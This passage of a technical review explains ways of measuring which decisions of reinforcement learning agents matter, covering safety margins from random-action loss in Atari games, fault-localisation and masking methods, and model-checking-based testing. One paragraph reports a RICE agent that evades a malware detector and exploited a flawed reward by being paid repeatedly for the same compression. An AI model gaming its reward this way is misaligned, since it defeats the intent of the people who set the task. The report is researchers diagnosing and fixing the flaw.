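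This stopping rule works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a burst of random actions has a 5% chance of losing 20 units of reward and otherwise changes nothing. The expected loss is 1, but the first ten runs have a 60% chance of including no disaster. All ten differences are then 0, so the estimated error is also 0, and the procedure stops and records no loss. The formula assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and here they are far from it. The problem is probably small in Pong, where a single point is worth at most 1, but it could be serious in the freight applications that Grushin and colleagues are considering.

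The method is also slow. With six values of *n* and at least ten runs for each, testing one moment takes about 27,500 simulated steps, or fewer if some games end early. Collecting the data for four agents took around a week on a computer with one graphics card.

### Why uniformly random actions?

Besides the optimal policy and the undiscounted reward mentioned earlier, Grushin and colleagues also rejected variance and the worst action.

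The paper's argument against variance uses the earlier pair of states with 21 actions each, where variance is lower in the state in which abandoning the policy loses more reward. But the two losses it gives, 200 and 100, aren't quite comparable. In the first state, the policy's action earns 100 and the other twenty earn −100, so the agent loses 200 when it departs from its policy. Under the paper's own definition, though, the agent picks at random from all 21 actions, so it repeats the policy's choice one time in 21. Its average reward is then −1,900/21, or about −90.5, and the loss is about 190. The loss of 100 in the second state already includes these repeats; without them it would be 105. Either way, the loss in the first state is nearly twice the loss in the second, so the objection still holds.

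These repeats matter more in games with few actions. The space shooter Beamrider has nine actions by default, according to the Farama Foundation's *BeamRider* page, so a random action matches the policy's choice one time in nine. In Pong, where two buttons produce each effect, a third of random actions do what the policy would have done. Sixteen random actions therefore include about 14 departures from the policy in Beamrider but only about 11 in Pong. Grushin and colleagues suggest treating the number of random actions as roughly the number of mistakes an agent can make without losing much reward, which slightly overstates that number in both games.

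*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* rejects measuring the loss from the worst action because this would mean relying on the agent to identify that action. The action that the agent rates worst may be harmless, and the measured loss would then be too low. The paper adds that the policy may be wrong in the very ways that the measurement is supposed to reveal.

This is a good reason not to trust the agent's ranking, but for short disturbances the worst case can be measured without it. For a single step in Beamrider, a researcher could simulate all nine actions and see which one does the most damage. This soon becomes impossible for longer disturbances, since 16 steps allow 9¹⁶ sequences, or nearly two quadrillion. An average over random sequences is much easier to estimate, but one disastrous sequence among thousands of harmless ones hardly changes it.

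### From expected losses to safety margins

A supervisor may not know how to use an estimate that 16 random actions would lose 2.3 units of reward, so Grushin and colleagues start from the loss instead. The user chooses a tolerable loss, ζ, and the safety margin is the largest number of random actions that keeps the expected loss within ζ. Every smaller number must also keep it within ζ. If the expected loss from one random action exceeds ζ, the margin is 0.

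Because simulation is too slow for live use, they prepare a lookup table that converts a proxy score into a margin. They run 1,000 episodes (complete games) and choose one moment from each. For that moment they record the proxy score and measure the random-action loss for *n* = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. In half of the episodes they choose the moment at random. In the other half they choose the moment whose score is farthest from any already recorded, because most moments have low scores and random choice alone would give them too few high ones.

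For each *n*, they then plot loss against proxy score and smooth the points into a continuous distribution. At every score they find the 95th percentile of the loss, the level that 95% of moments with that score do not exceed. Where this curve falls as the score rises, they lift it to its previous level, so that a higher score never produces a larger margin. The result might look like this, with invented numbers:

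| Proxy score | *n* = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Margin if ζ = 0.5 | Margin if ζ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1 | 4 |
| High | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0 | 1 |

While the agent is working, the system only has to compute the proxy score and look up the matching row. The margin is in units a person can understand.

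Using the 95th percentile protects the user from many of the proxy's mistakes. If some moments with low scores have high losses, they raise the percentile and shrink the margin for all moments with similar scores. But a poor proxy makes safe situations look dangerous. If the proxy were a random number, losses would have the same distribution at every score, so every moment would get the same margin and the 95% guarantee would still hold. A table can therefore pass a statistical test of its percentiles without helping anyone decide which moments need attention.

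The 95% guarantee means that the random-action loss stays within ζ at about 95% of the moments with a given score. That loss is an average over many possible futures, so the guarantee doesn't give the agent a 95% chance of losing no more than ζ on a particular occasion. If the agent loses 20 in 4% of the possible futures and nothing in the rest, the expected loss is 0.8. The moment is within a tolerance of 1, despite the 4% chance of losing 20.

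*Apprentice* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar count to train game-playing agents, but replaces the random actions with deliberately bad ones. Zhou and colleagues wrote a simple expert program for each of nine browser games. At each step, their method reverses the expert's choice, for example by not pressing a key that the expert would press, and repeats the bad action up to *N* times. The expert then takes over for a fixed period. A state's slack is the largest number of bad actions after which the game is still not lost, and states with less slack get more weight in training. Giving all states equal weight instead lowered the agent's success rate across 45 tasks from 57.8% to 40.6%.

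Their bad action comes from hand-written rules, so it doesn't depend on what the trained agent has learned. But someone has to write an expert for each game, and the slack measures only whether the game continues, not how much reward the agent loses. The result is also about training, so it doesn't show that slack would help a supervisor.

Zhou and colleagues handle lost positions better than safety margins do. They give a state no extra weight if the expert cannot save the game even without a bad action. Random actions do no further harm in a lost position, so its true safety margin is as large as it can be. A supervisor who took a large margin to mean that all was well would be seriously mistaken.

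### Testing the margins in Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues trained two agents for each of two Atari games. The Pong agents won by an average of 20 to 21 points, where 21 is the maximum. In Beamrider, the player steers a ship from side to side, shoots enemy ships and avoids debris. The Beamrider agents averaged about 7,000 points, which Grushin and colleagues describe as an intermediate level of skill.

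Each game had one agent trained with APE-X, which learns Q-values, and one trained with A3C, which learns a probability for each action. The proxy score was the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values for APE-X, and between the highest and lowest log-probabilities for A3C.

They report Beamrider margins for tolerances of 0.5 and 1, which look tiny next to a score of 7,000. These tolerances probably refer to clipped rewards. Machado and colleagues describe the common practice of replacing each reward with 1, 0 or −1, depending on its sign. On that scale, a loss of 1 means destroying roughly one fewer enemy in the near future. Points in Beamrider come from destroying enemies, so losing a ship reduces the reward only if the agent then destroys fewer of them. A user who considered losing the ship a disaster in itself would need a different reward.

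For the A3C agent in Beamrider, one random action made little difference to the reward unless the proxy score was above 5. At a score of 5, the agent's most probable action is about 150 times as likely as its least probable one. Sixteen random actions noticeably reduced the reward even at moments with a score of 1. The relationship between score and lost reward was noisy throughout, and with up to four random actions, many of the highest-scoring moments had a measured loss of about 0.

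The A3C agent in Pong had a different problem. It won almost every point, but scores between 4 and 8 were too low for how important those moments were. An agent can evidently play well without having accurate scores for the actions it rejects.

To check the 95% figure, Grushin and colleagues built the percentile curves from 800 of the 1,000 moments, after removing the 5% with the highest scores. They then counted how many of the other 200 had losses within the predicted limit. They did this for all 24 combinations of game, training method and *n*:

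| Agent | Lowest share within the limit | Highest share within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, APE-X | 93% | 97.5% |
| Pong, A3C | 97% | 100% |
| Beamrider, APE-X | 94% | 95.5% |
| Beamrider, A3C | 94.5% | 97.5% |

These results are good. With 200 moments, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so even the 93% is consistent with a true rate of 95%. The limits for the A3C agent in Pong were clearly too cautious. Grushin and colleagues suspect that they smoothed the data too broadly, which would let high losses at high scores raise the limits at slightly lower scores.

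They also calculated how far off the percentiles could be in theory. After smoothing, each score is backed by the equivalent of only 35 to 51 moments, so a limit meant to cover 95% of moments might cover as few as 85%. They consider this calculation rough and trust the direct test more. But the direct test combines moments with all scores, so it could miss a shortfall at the highest scores, where a supervisor most needs the margin to be right. The final tables also omit the 5% of moments with the highest scores because the data there were too sparse, so a very high score may have no entry.

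### When 32 random actions do less harm than 16

For the APE-X agent in Pong, the 95th percentile of the loss was almost always lower for 32 random actions than for 16, even though one would expect more random actions to do more damage. At some higher scores, the 95th percentile for 32 actions was also lower than for 8.

Grushin and colleagues found that a burst of random actions could leave the agent "confused". It sometimes lost a second point after the burst had ended and it was following its own policy again. In some cases this second loss was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

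Under the formula for the *n*-step loss, the loss from 32 random actions equals the loss from 16 plus the discounted one-step losses over the next 16 steps. If the total falls, those one-step losses must be negative on average. This means that at the positions the agent reaches after 16 random actions, another random action is sometimes better than the one the policy would choose. The agent plays ordinary Pong almost perfectly, but it probably saw few such positions in training.

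This is useful to know, and a score computed from one undisturbed moment would not reveal it. It also complicates the safety margin. When this agent can tolerate 16 random actions, it can almost always tolerate 32, so its table has almost no margins from 16 to 31.

Overestimating the margin is more dangerous than underestimating it. Grushin and colleagues give an example in which a researcher measures only 1, 2 and 4 random actions and finds the loss tolerable each time, but the loss from 3 would exceed the limit. The true margin is 2, but the table gives 4. They recommend measuring more values of *n*, especially for agents like this one. Measuring every number from 1 to 32 would take more than five times as many runs as the six values they used.

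### Do small margins give warning of a lost ship?

Accurate percentiles are of little use to a supervisor unless small margins come before real failures. Grushin and colleagues tested this in 100 episodes of Beamrider for each agent, by calculating the safety margin one, two and four steps before the agent lost its ship. They left Pong out because the agents there rarely lost a point. The average margins were:

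| Agent | ζ | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| APE-X | 1 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 1 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

Four steps before the loss, the A3C agent's margin was already far below its average, while the APE-X agent's was about normal and fell only in the last two steps.

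The most prominent result is that the A3C agent's proxy score one step before the loss was among the highest 5% of all scores in 47% of cases. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising only 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of an agent's errors. For the APE-X agent, the score was in the top 5% in 22% of cases, so the same supervision could prevent closer to a fifth of its errors.

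Both figures are well above the 5% that a random alarm would achieve, so the scores contain information about approaching failure. This is somewhat surprising, because random-action loss itself is low when the agent's own move is the mistake. The alarm works only because the proxy score tends to stay high then.

The exact numbers deserve some caution, though. Grushin and colleagues trained only one agent with each method, so the difference between 47% and 22% may have little to do with A3C and APE-X in general. The 100 episodes may also have been quite similar to one another. Two steps before the loss, the A3C agent's margin was essentially the same every time (its standard deviation was 0.00 at both tolerances). This is partly because the margins can take only seven values. But the game is also deterministic, and a fixed agent may lose its ship in much the same way each time, in which case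 100 episodes provide less evidence than they seem to.

The lookup tables are also least reliable near the end of an episode, because Grushin and colleagues never chose a moment from the last 32 steps when collecting data. If the losses they studied were the ones that ended episodes, all the margins before those losses came from data on earlier and possibly quite different situations. The 47% and 22% figures are not affected because they depend only on the proxy score.

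Supervising 5% of decisions could still be a lot of work. An episode of 2,000 steps would have 100 alarms. If one of them comes just before the loss in about half of the episodes, only one alarm in roughly 200 immediately precedes a loss. Some of the others may point to real dangers that the agent handled well, but the supervisor would still have to respond to them.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody intervened, so the experiment shows that alarms often came before losses, but not that a supervisor could have prevented any of those losses. At the usual rate of 15 decisions a second, an alarm one step before the loss leaves a fifteenth of a second to act, and an alarm four steps before leaves about a quarter of a second. A person could barely react in that time, let alone work out what to do. Even an instant correction might fail if the ship could no longer get out of the way.

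People have successfully supervised Atari agents under easier conditions. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) slowed the games down so that a researcher could watch every frame for the first four and a half hours of training and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. A program trained on the researcher's decisions then took over. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. This shows that intervention can work, but the researcher watched everything rather than only 5% of decisions.

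Saunders and colleagues also deliberately chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. They explain that losing a point in Pong is often different, because the critical error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. At the usual rate of four frames per step, four steps cover only 16 frames.

A researcher could use the same simulator to measure how many of the Beamrider losses were still preventable. They could reload the game 1, 4, 16 and 64 steps before each loss, let a stronger agent take over, and count how many ships survive. To test whether the proxy score helps choose when to intervene, they could let the stronger agent take over briefly at 5% of steps, chosen by score in some games and at random in others, and compare the number of ships lost.

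## What changes when many decisions are replaced at once?

Random-action loss covers one unbroken stretch of decisions. But important decisions can be far apart, and one can make up for another. Suppose an agent has to stop the flow through a pipe with two valves and closes both. If a coin toss sets one valve, the other still stops the flow, so each decision scores zero when tested alone. If separate coin tosses set both valves, the flow continues a quarter of the time.

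Testing decisions one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. Suppose the agent has to start the flow instead, which requires both valves to be open. Deciding either valve by coin toss then reduces successes by half. These two separate losses add up to 100%, but deciding both valves by coin toss loses only 75% of successes.

The formula for the *n*-step loss shows where the missing quarter comes from in the first case. Deciding the first valve by coin toss loses nothing, because the agent will close the second. But half the time the toss leaves the first valve open, which an undisturbed agent never does, and deciding the second valve by coin toss then loses half of the successes.

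Nobody can test every combination, since even 30 decisions have more than a billion subsets. Researchers have instead sampled random combinations or trained a second network to find decisions that the agent can do without.

### Counting successes and failures

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, adapt a debugging technique called fault localisation. A programmer runs many tests and looks for lines of code that run more often in the failing tests than in the passing ones. Pouget and colleagues treat the agent's decisions like lines of code:

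1. Choose a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a condition for success, such as a minimum reward.
2. Run the agent. Each time it reaches a new state, switch that state to the default action with a fixed probability (40% in the pole-balancing task CartPole and 20% elsewhere). If the agent returns to the state during the same run, treat it the same way as before.
3. Record whether the run succeeded.
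4. After many runs (5,000 for the simpler tasks), count how often the runs that visited each state succeeded and failed, with the policy's action and with the default.
5. Convert the four counts into a score and rank the states.

The counts are useful only if states recur, and Atari screens rarely repeat exactly. Pouget and colleagues therefore shrink each screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels with coarse brightness levels, and count screens that become identical as a single state.

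This procedure can detect the redundancy between the valves. If the default is a coin toss and the switching rate is 20%, the second valve is open in 10% of runs. Switching the first valve to the default then causes failure 5% of the time, even though testing that valve alone would show no loss. A higher switching rate would make this effect stronger, but if the rate is too high, nearly every run fails and the counts provide little information.

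One of the scoring formulas is called Ochiai. In debugging, it divides the number of failing tests that executed a line by the square root of (all failing tests × all tests that executed the line). Pouget and colleagues print this version. Applied literally to their counts, it would favour states where the policy's own action tends to accompany failure. To rank helpful decisions, success presumably has to take the place of the bug:

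*score(s) = a / √((a + b)(a + c))*

Here *a* is the number of successful runs in which the policy acted in state *s*, *b* is the number of successful runs in which the default acted there, and *c* is the number of failed runs in which the policy acted there. The score is high if the policy acted in *s* in most successful runs and most runs in which it acted there were successful.

### How much of the policy can go?

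To test a ranking, Pouget and colleagues build a pruned policy, which uses the original policy in the top-ranked states and the default action everywhere else. They add states from the top of the ranking until the agent recovers 90% of its original reward. For Atari games, they measure the reward relative to that of a random player. These are some of the results when the default is to repeat the previous action:

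| Task | States kept | Steps using the policy | States kept, random ranking | Steps using the policy, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 65% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 79% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 100% | 99% |
| Atlantis | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

CartPole is the clearest success. The agent has to keep a pole upright on a cart, and states where the pole is close to falling tend to rank highest. These states are rare, so the agent can repeat its last action most of the time.

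The share of states pruned can mislead. In Atlantis and StarGunner, the pruned policy drops at least half of the states, yet the original policy still chooses 99% of the actions, so most of the dropped states must be ones the agent rarely visits. Of the 23 Atari games, 17 reach the 90% target, and in 13 of those the original policy still chooses the action in at least 84% of steps. In Phoenix, the random ranking reaches the target using the original policy in 92% of steps, compared with 97% for the fault-localisation ranking. The claim that only a small share of decisions matters therefore holds up well in CartPole and Pong, but much less well in most of the other games.

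In the other six games, the pruned policy never reaches the target. It also uses the default action in any state that the ranking runs never visited, so missing the target doesn't show that every decision in these games matters. In Boxing, about 75% of the states the agent met were new, and it recovered only 30% of its performance even after Pouget and colleagues restored the policy's action in every ranked state. A better description of the states can help. In Breakout, describing them by the approximate positions of the ball and paddle reduced the share of steps that needed the policy from 54% to 41%.

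The way they plot the results also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They use four scoring formulas and take the best result at each point, so the two percentages for a game may come from different rankings. They also report the best performance achieved with at most a given share of states restored, because restoring a state sometimes makes the agent perform worse. The restored decision can lead the agent to states where it needs other decisions that are still missing.

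### Separating cause from coincidence

A state can get a high Ochiai score because runs that reach it are already going well. In this invented example, the policy acts in 80% of visits to each state:

| State | Policy: succeeded / failed | Default: succeeded / failed | Ochiai score | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive moment | 480 / 320 | 20 / 180 | 0.76 | 50 points |
| Irrelevant moment | 400 / 400 | 100 / 100 | 0.63 | 0 |
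| Game already won | 400 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0.89 | 0 |

The state in which the agent has already won gets the highest score, although every run that reaches it succeeds whatever the agent does. The last column avoids this mistake by comparing the success rates with and without the policy's action. Because chance alone determines which visits use the default, the difference estimates the effect of the decision itself, which statisticians call an average treatment effect. Tarantula, another of the four formulas, also avoids the mistake by comparing the share of successful runs in which the policy chose the action with the share of failed runs in which it did. These shares are equal if the decision makes no difference.

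McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, use a causal effect as the score. This is essentially random-action loss for a single step, so by this definition both valves would again score zero. McNamee and Chockler leave interactions between decisions to future work. However, they say they otherwise follow a similar procedure to Pouget and colleagues, and if they estimated the effect from runs with many random actions, their scores would reflect some of the redundancy.

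In 20 small grid worlds where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava, the causal ranking recovered the original reward about as well as fault localisation. This isn't very surprising, since fault localisation already randomises the decisions and differs mainly in how it summarises the results. The causal score is easier to interpret, though, because it measures how much return a decision adds.

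### Learning which actions can be random

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids counting states by training a second neural network, called a mask. At every step, the mask takes the current state as input and either lets the agent's action through or replaces it with a different, random one. The agent's policy stays fixed. The mask is trained to keep the agent's average return as close as possible to the original while replacing as many actions as it can. A state's importance is the probability that the mask lets the agent's action through in that state.

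The mask operates throughout a run, so it learns which decisions can be random *together*. In the example where the agent has to stop the flow, the mask could randomise one valve but not both. If it always protected the same valve, the decision about that valve would score near 1 and the other near 0, even though the two are interchangeable. A low score therefore means that the agent can do without the decision as long as it keeps certain others.

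*StateMask* compares only total returns, so a gain from replacing one decision can cancel out a loss from replacing another. Suppose randomising one good decision loses 5 units of reward and randomising one bad decision gains 5. Randomising both leaves the total unchanged, and the mask may mark both decisions as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such pairs.

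*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents the group's later method, which has a simpler training goal. The method assumes that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the policy's own. Masking then cannot raise the return, so the mask is trained to maximise the return plus a small bonus for each randomised action. It randomises a decision roughly when the expected loss in return is smaller than the bonus, given the other decisions it randomises. The simpler goal reduced training time by about 17%.

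The assumption can fail when the agent makes a mistake, as in state C of the earlier example, and it probably failed for the "confused" APE-X agent in Pong. This is a potential problem for *RICE*, which aims to improve agents that have stopped learning but still make mistakes. *StateMask* had already compared its own objective with one that maximises the return, and its own worked better for partly trained agents.

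A mask can reveal redundancy that is otherwise hard to see. One agent in *RICE* alters malware to get it past a detector. It often compressed the file several times in a row and received similar rewards each time, but the mask gave only the first compression a high score. Cheng and colleagues found that the reward was based on comparing each new version with the original file, not with the previous version, so the agent could be rewarded repeatedly for the same improvement. After they corrected this and increased the intermediate rewards, a newly trained agent evaded the detector 72% of the time, up from 42%. Testing one decision at a time might have missed the problem, because if a random action had replaced the first compression, the agent would probably have compressed the file one step later with much the same result.

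### Learning from recorded runs

Other methods learn from recorded runs without replacing any actions. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) relates an agent's states and actions to a game's final result using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions from similarities between examples. According to *StateMask*, this works poorly in long games.

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) uses only video frames and the final return. One network learns to predict the return from a video. A second learns to select a small set of frames so that the first can still predict the return from them, but not from the remaining frames.

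In a grid world where the agent needs a key to open a locked door, the selected frames matched those that people had labelled as critical fairly well, with an F1 score of 80%. (F1 combines the share of selected frames that people had labelled as critical with the share of labelled frames that the method selected.) The method's scores for frames also depended on earlier decisions. Frames around the opening of an ordinary door averaged 67 out of 100 if the agent didn't have the key and 81 if it did.

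But a frame can predict the outcome without containing an important decision. In Pong, a frame showing the ball behind the paddle is excellent evidence that the agent will lose the point, but nothing the agent does then can prevent that. A method that uses only recordings cannot directly distinguish such a frame from the one in which the agent made its mistake.

### Testing the scores with more random actions

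The first test in *StateMask* checks whether masking preserves the return. Across ten games, the average difference in return was 5.2%, and the largest was 15%. These figures mean little without the share of actions that the mask replaced, since a mask that replaces none would show no difference. In five of the games, Cheng and colleagues gave no bonus for replacing actions. One of these was CartPole, where the reported difference was 0.00%.

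Their fidelity test, which comes from *EDGE*, is more informative. It takes the longest unbroken stretch among the steps with the highest scores, replays the game up to that point, forces random actions throughout the stretch and then lets the agent finish. If the reward changes by *d* out of a possible *dₘₐₓ*, and the stretch covers *l* of the run's *L* steps, then

*fidelity = log(d / dₘₐₓ) − log(l / L)*

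The score counts the size of the change in reward, not its direction. Because the formula adjusts for length, a stretch that covers 10% of the run and changes the reward by half the maximum scores 1.61 (using natural logarithms). A stretch that covers 1% and changes the reward by 5% of the maximum gets the same score. A high score can therefore come from a small effect over a very short stretch.

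*StateMask* had higher fidelity than *EDGE*, state values and a Q-value gap in all ten games. Cheng and colleagues also attacked the agents by interfering with their actions at the 10% of steps that each method scored highest. The Pong agent normally won about 91% of points. Its win rate fell by 85 percentage points when *StateMask* chose the steps, compared with 63 for *EDGE*, 36 for the Q-value gap and less than 1 for state values. *StateMask*'s lead over *EDGE* was much smaller in the board game Connect 4, where the win rate fell by 35 and 33 percentage points respectively.

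These tests favour *StateMask* because they use much the same intervention as its training. The mask learns where random actions do little harm, and the fidelity test then forces random actions at the steps where the mask leaves the agent's actions unchanged. The results are good evidence that the mask can predict the effects of random actions, but they don't show that it would be better at finding the agent's own mistakes, or decisions where only one unlikely action is disastrous.

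Liu and colleagues used a similar attack in Pong. Interfering at the 30 frames their method chose lowered the win rate by 78 points, or by 86 when they trained it on videos of several agents. Interfering at 30 random frames, without any ranking, still lowered it by about 55. Four older methods that they list for comparison lowered it by only 20 to 30 points, although those figures come from the *EDGE* experiments and the conditions may differ. Redundancy is one possible explanation for why these methods did worse than random choice. If the highest scores all cluster around one shot, the attack uses most of its 30 frames on a point that the agent has already lost, while random frames are spread over several shots.

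The video method also transferred badly when it was trained on only one agent. On agents it had never seen, its chosen frames lowered the win rate by 31 to 40 points, compared with 50 to 63 for random frames. With training on several agents, the drop was 77 to 85 points. A ranking that works well for one policy may therefore be worse than a random choice for another, even in the same game.

People's judgements provide a test that doesn't depend on random actions. Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of a simulated penalty shootout in which each of four methods highlighted the moments it identified as critical. *StateMask* matched intuition best according to 71% of them for a strong agent and 59% for a weaker one. But this was a convenience sample, and matching people's intuition doesn't guarantee that the highlighted decisions affect the result.

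*RICE* offers a more practical test. Cheng and colleagues continued training each agent, starting some of the games from a state that the mask considered critical. As a comparison, they started from randomly chosen states that the agent had visited. The average rewards were:

| Task | Before further training | Random starting states | States chosen by the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
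| Blockchain mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Simulated driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

The mask made little difference for the robot but helped considerably in the other three tasks. These results are better evidence that the scores are useful for more than predicting the effects of random actions, because the agent was not forced to act randomly during this test. Cheng and colleagues point out that some critical states still make poor starting points, because the agent may already have learned the best action there.

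## What if importance is measured against the best and worst possible behaviour?

Random tests can miss a disaster that only one rare sequence of actions would cause. With a complete model of the environment, which gives the probability of every outcome of every action, a computer can instead calculate the results of the best and worst possible behaviour. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) uses these calculations to choose which of an agent's decisions to test.

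They mainly test safety. The tester supplies the model, the policy, a safety property such as "never enters the lava", and the probability with which the property must hold. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates two bounds for every state. The optimistic bound, *O(s)*, is the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve from state *s*, and the pessimistic bound is the lowest. The program works backwards, adding one step at a time. For each action, it averages each bound over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. It then keeps the highest average for the optimistic bound and the lowest for the pessimistic one.

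The tested policy's performance must lie between the bounds. The state is safe whatever the agent does if the pessimistic bound meets the requirement, and it fails if the optimistic bound falls short.

The rank of a state is the largest difference that its actions make to the optimistic bound:

*O(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · O(s′), summed over the next states s′*

*rank(s) = maxₐ O(s, a) − minₐ O(s, a)*

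This measure is again the value of the best action minus the value of the worst, with the probability of staying safe as the return and the safest possible policy as the continuation policy. The values are calculated from the model, so they don't have the errors of learned Q-values.

Pranger and colleagues then repeat four steps:

1. Calculate the bounds and classify every state that they settle.
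2. Stop if the bounds nearly meet in every state.
3. Rank the states and look up the policy's action in the highest-ranked ones.
4. Delete the other actions in those states from the model and start again.

Each deletion leaves fewer possible policies, so the optimistic bound can only fall and the pessimistic bound can only rise.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot must have at least a 90% chance of staying safe. At a fork it can take a detour, which is safe 95% of the time, or go to a bridge. On the bridge it can walk, which is always safe, or run, which is safe 40% of the time.

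| | Bounds at the fork | Rank of the fork | Bounds on the bridge | Rank of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any query | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.60 |
| If the policy walks on the bridge | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
| If the policy runs on the bridge | 0.40 to 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 |

The bridge has the higher rank, so the tester queries the bridge first. If the policy walks there, this one query proves both states safe, whichever way the robot turns at the fork. If it runs, the bridge fails, the rank of the fork rises from 0.05 to 0.55, and the tester has to query the fork as well. The fork is safe at 95% if the robot takes the detour, and fails if it heads for the bridge.

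This also deals with the two redundant valves from the previous section. At first the first valve has a rank of 0, because the agent could still close the second. But the model includes the state in which the first valve is open, even if the agent never reaches it, and in that state the second valve has a rank of 1. If a query shows that the agent would leave the second valve open, the first valve's rank rises to 1.

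Ranking single decisions is enough, by the same cancelling argument used for *n*-step loss. The optimistic bound minus a policy's actual probability of staying safe equals the expected sum of what each of its actions gives up, and no action gives up more than the rank of its state. If every rank is zero, the bounds are equal. Small ranks can still add up. A rank of 0.001 at each of 200 steps could leave the bounds as much as 0.2 apart, so the tester has to check the bounds themselves before stopping.

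### From a small grid to two million states

The first test is a grid of 49 cells in which the agent can face four ways, making 196 states. Slippery tiles surround a patch of lava, and the agent must avoid the lava with certainty. For an agent that always started from the same place in training, 33 queries were enough to classify 145 states as safe and the other 51 as failing. When Pranger and colleagues kept the model checking but chose the queries at random, they had to query almost every state.

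Not all of the 51 failing states represent mistakes that would occur in use. The count includes any state where no policy could meet the requirement, and the agent might never reach some of the others from its usual starting point. One round of queries proved that a second agent, trained from random starting points, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

The second test has 25,517 states. A drone must have at least a 95% probability of reaching a goal in the wind without hitting a building or leaving the area. Other researchers had designed the drone's policies to be safe. At the three lowest of five noise levels, the policies met the requirement in every state where any policy could. At the two highest, they fell short in 15 and 775 states where a better policy would have met it.

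Random testing also found failures here, but it couldn't show which were avoidable. With 50,000 queries at the second-highest noise level, an average of 613 tests failed, although only 15 states were avoidably unsafe. Most of those failures must have come from states where no policy could meet the requirement, or happened by chance in states that met it.

The third test, Atari's Skiing, has about 2.2 million states. Pranger and colleagues grouped similar high-ranking states into clusters and ran the agent from 20% of the states in each. If any run ended in a collision, they marked the whole cluster as failing; otherwise, they marked it as safe. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, about as expected from testing a fifth of the states. Larger clusters reduced the number of tests less, because one failure marked more states as failing and the next rounds had to test around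 them.

Clustering gives up the guarantee, as the paper acknowledges. If 3 of the 25 states in a cluster are unsafe, a random sample of 5 misses all three about half the time. If only one is unsafe, the sample misses it 80% of the time. Neighbouring states often behave alike, which helps, but the sampling is still likely to miss an isolated error.

The method can also rank decisions by their effect on reward. On a 426-state map of part of Barcelona, the agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The high-ranking states were the crossings, and queries there revealed several wrong turns.

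### What the guarantee covers

The proof applies to the model, and the real environment may differ from it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) makes the general point that interpreting a method's guarantee requires knowing what its abstraction leaves out. If the drone's model underestimates the gusts between two buildings, the calculated bounds can be exact for the model but wrong for the real drone.

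In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied model checking to a public model of sepsis treatment with 716 patient states, built from about 17,000 patient records. In this model, the best possible policy saves 87.5% of patients and the worst saves 63.3%. About one patient in eight therefore dies even with the best treatment, and treatment decisions can change the survival rate by up to 24 percentage points.

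These figures are exact for the model, but each state is a cluster of patients who may differ in ways that matter for treatment. The records also date from 2001 to 2012, and Gross repeats the model creators' warning that nobody should use the model to guide medical practice.

The method of Pranger and colleagues also works only for deterministic policies, for which one query shows what the agent would always do in a state. They plan to extend it to policies that choose actions at random.

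The choice of safety property also matters. The agent in the lava grid can avoid the lava forever by standing still, so the optimistic bound can describe a policy that is perfectly safe but never reaches the goal. A tester who cares about both safety and reaching the goal has to include both in the property.

### Perfect play after the decision

The first ranking assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the decision in question. In the worked example, the fork's initial rank is only 0.05, and the bridge looks slightly better than the detour, because a perfect agent would walk across it. But for a robot that runs on bridges, taking the bridge lowers the chance of staying safe from 95% to 40%.

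Repeated queries correct this, because each one replaces the assumed perfect play in a state with the policy's own choice. When a decision turns out to be unsafe, the states leading to it rise in the ranking, and the known unsafe region grows outwards from the hazard. The assumption is a bigger problem for anyone who uses only the first ranking or stops after a few queries.

One can instead let the agent itself continue. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents many times from intermediate steps of failed runs and counted how often the restarted runs succeeded. They define the point of no return as the step after which they can rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 15%. All 47 failed runs of their main agent had such a point.

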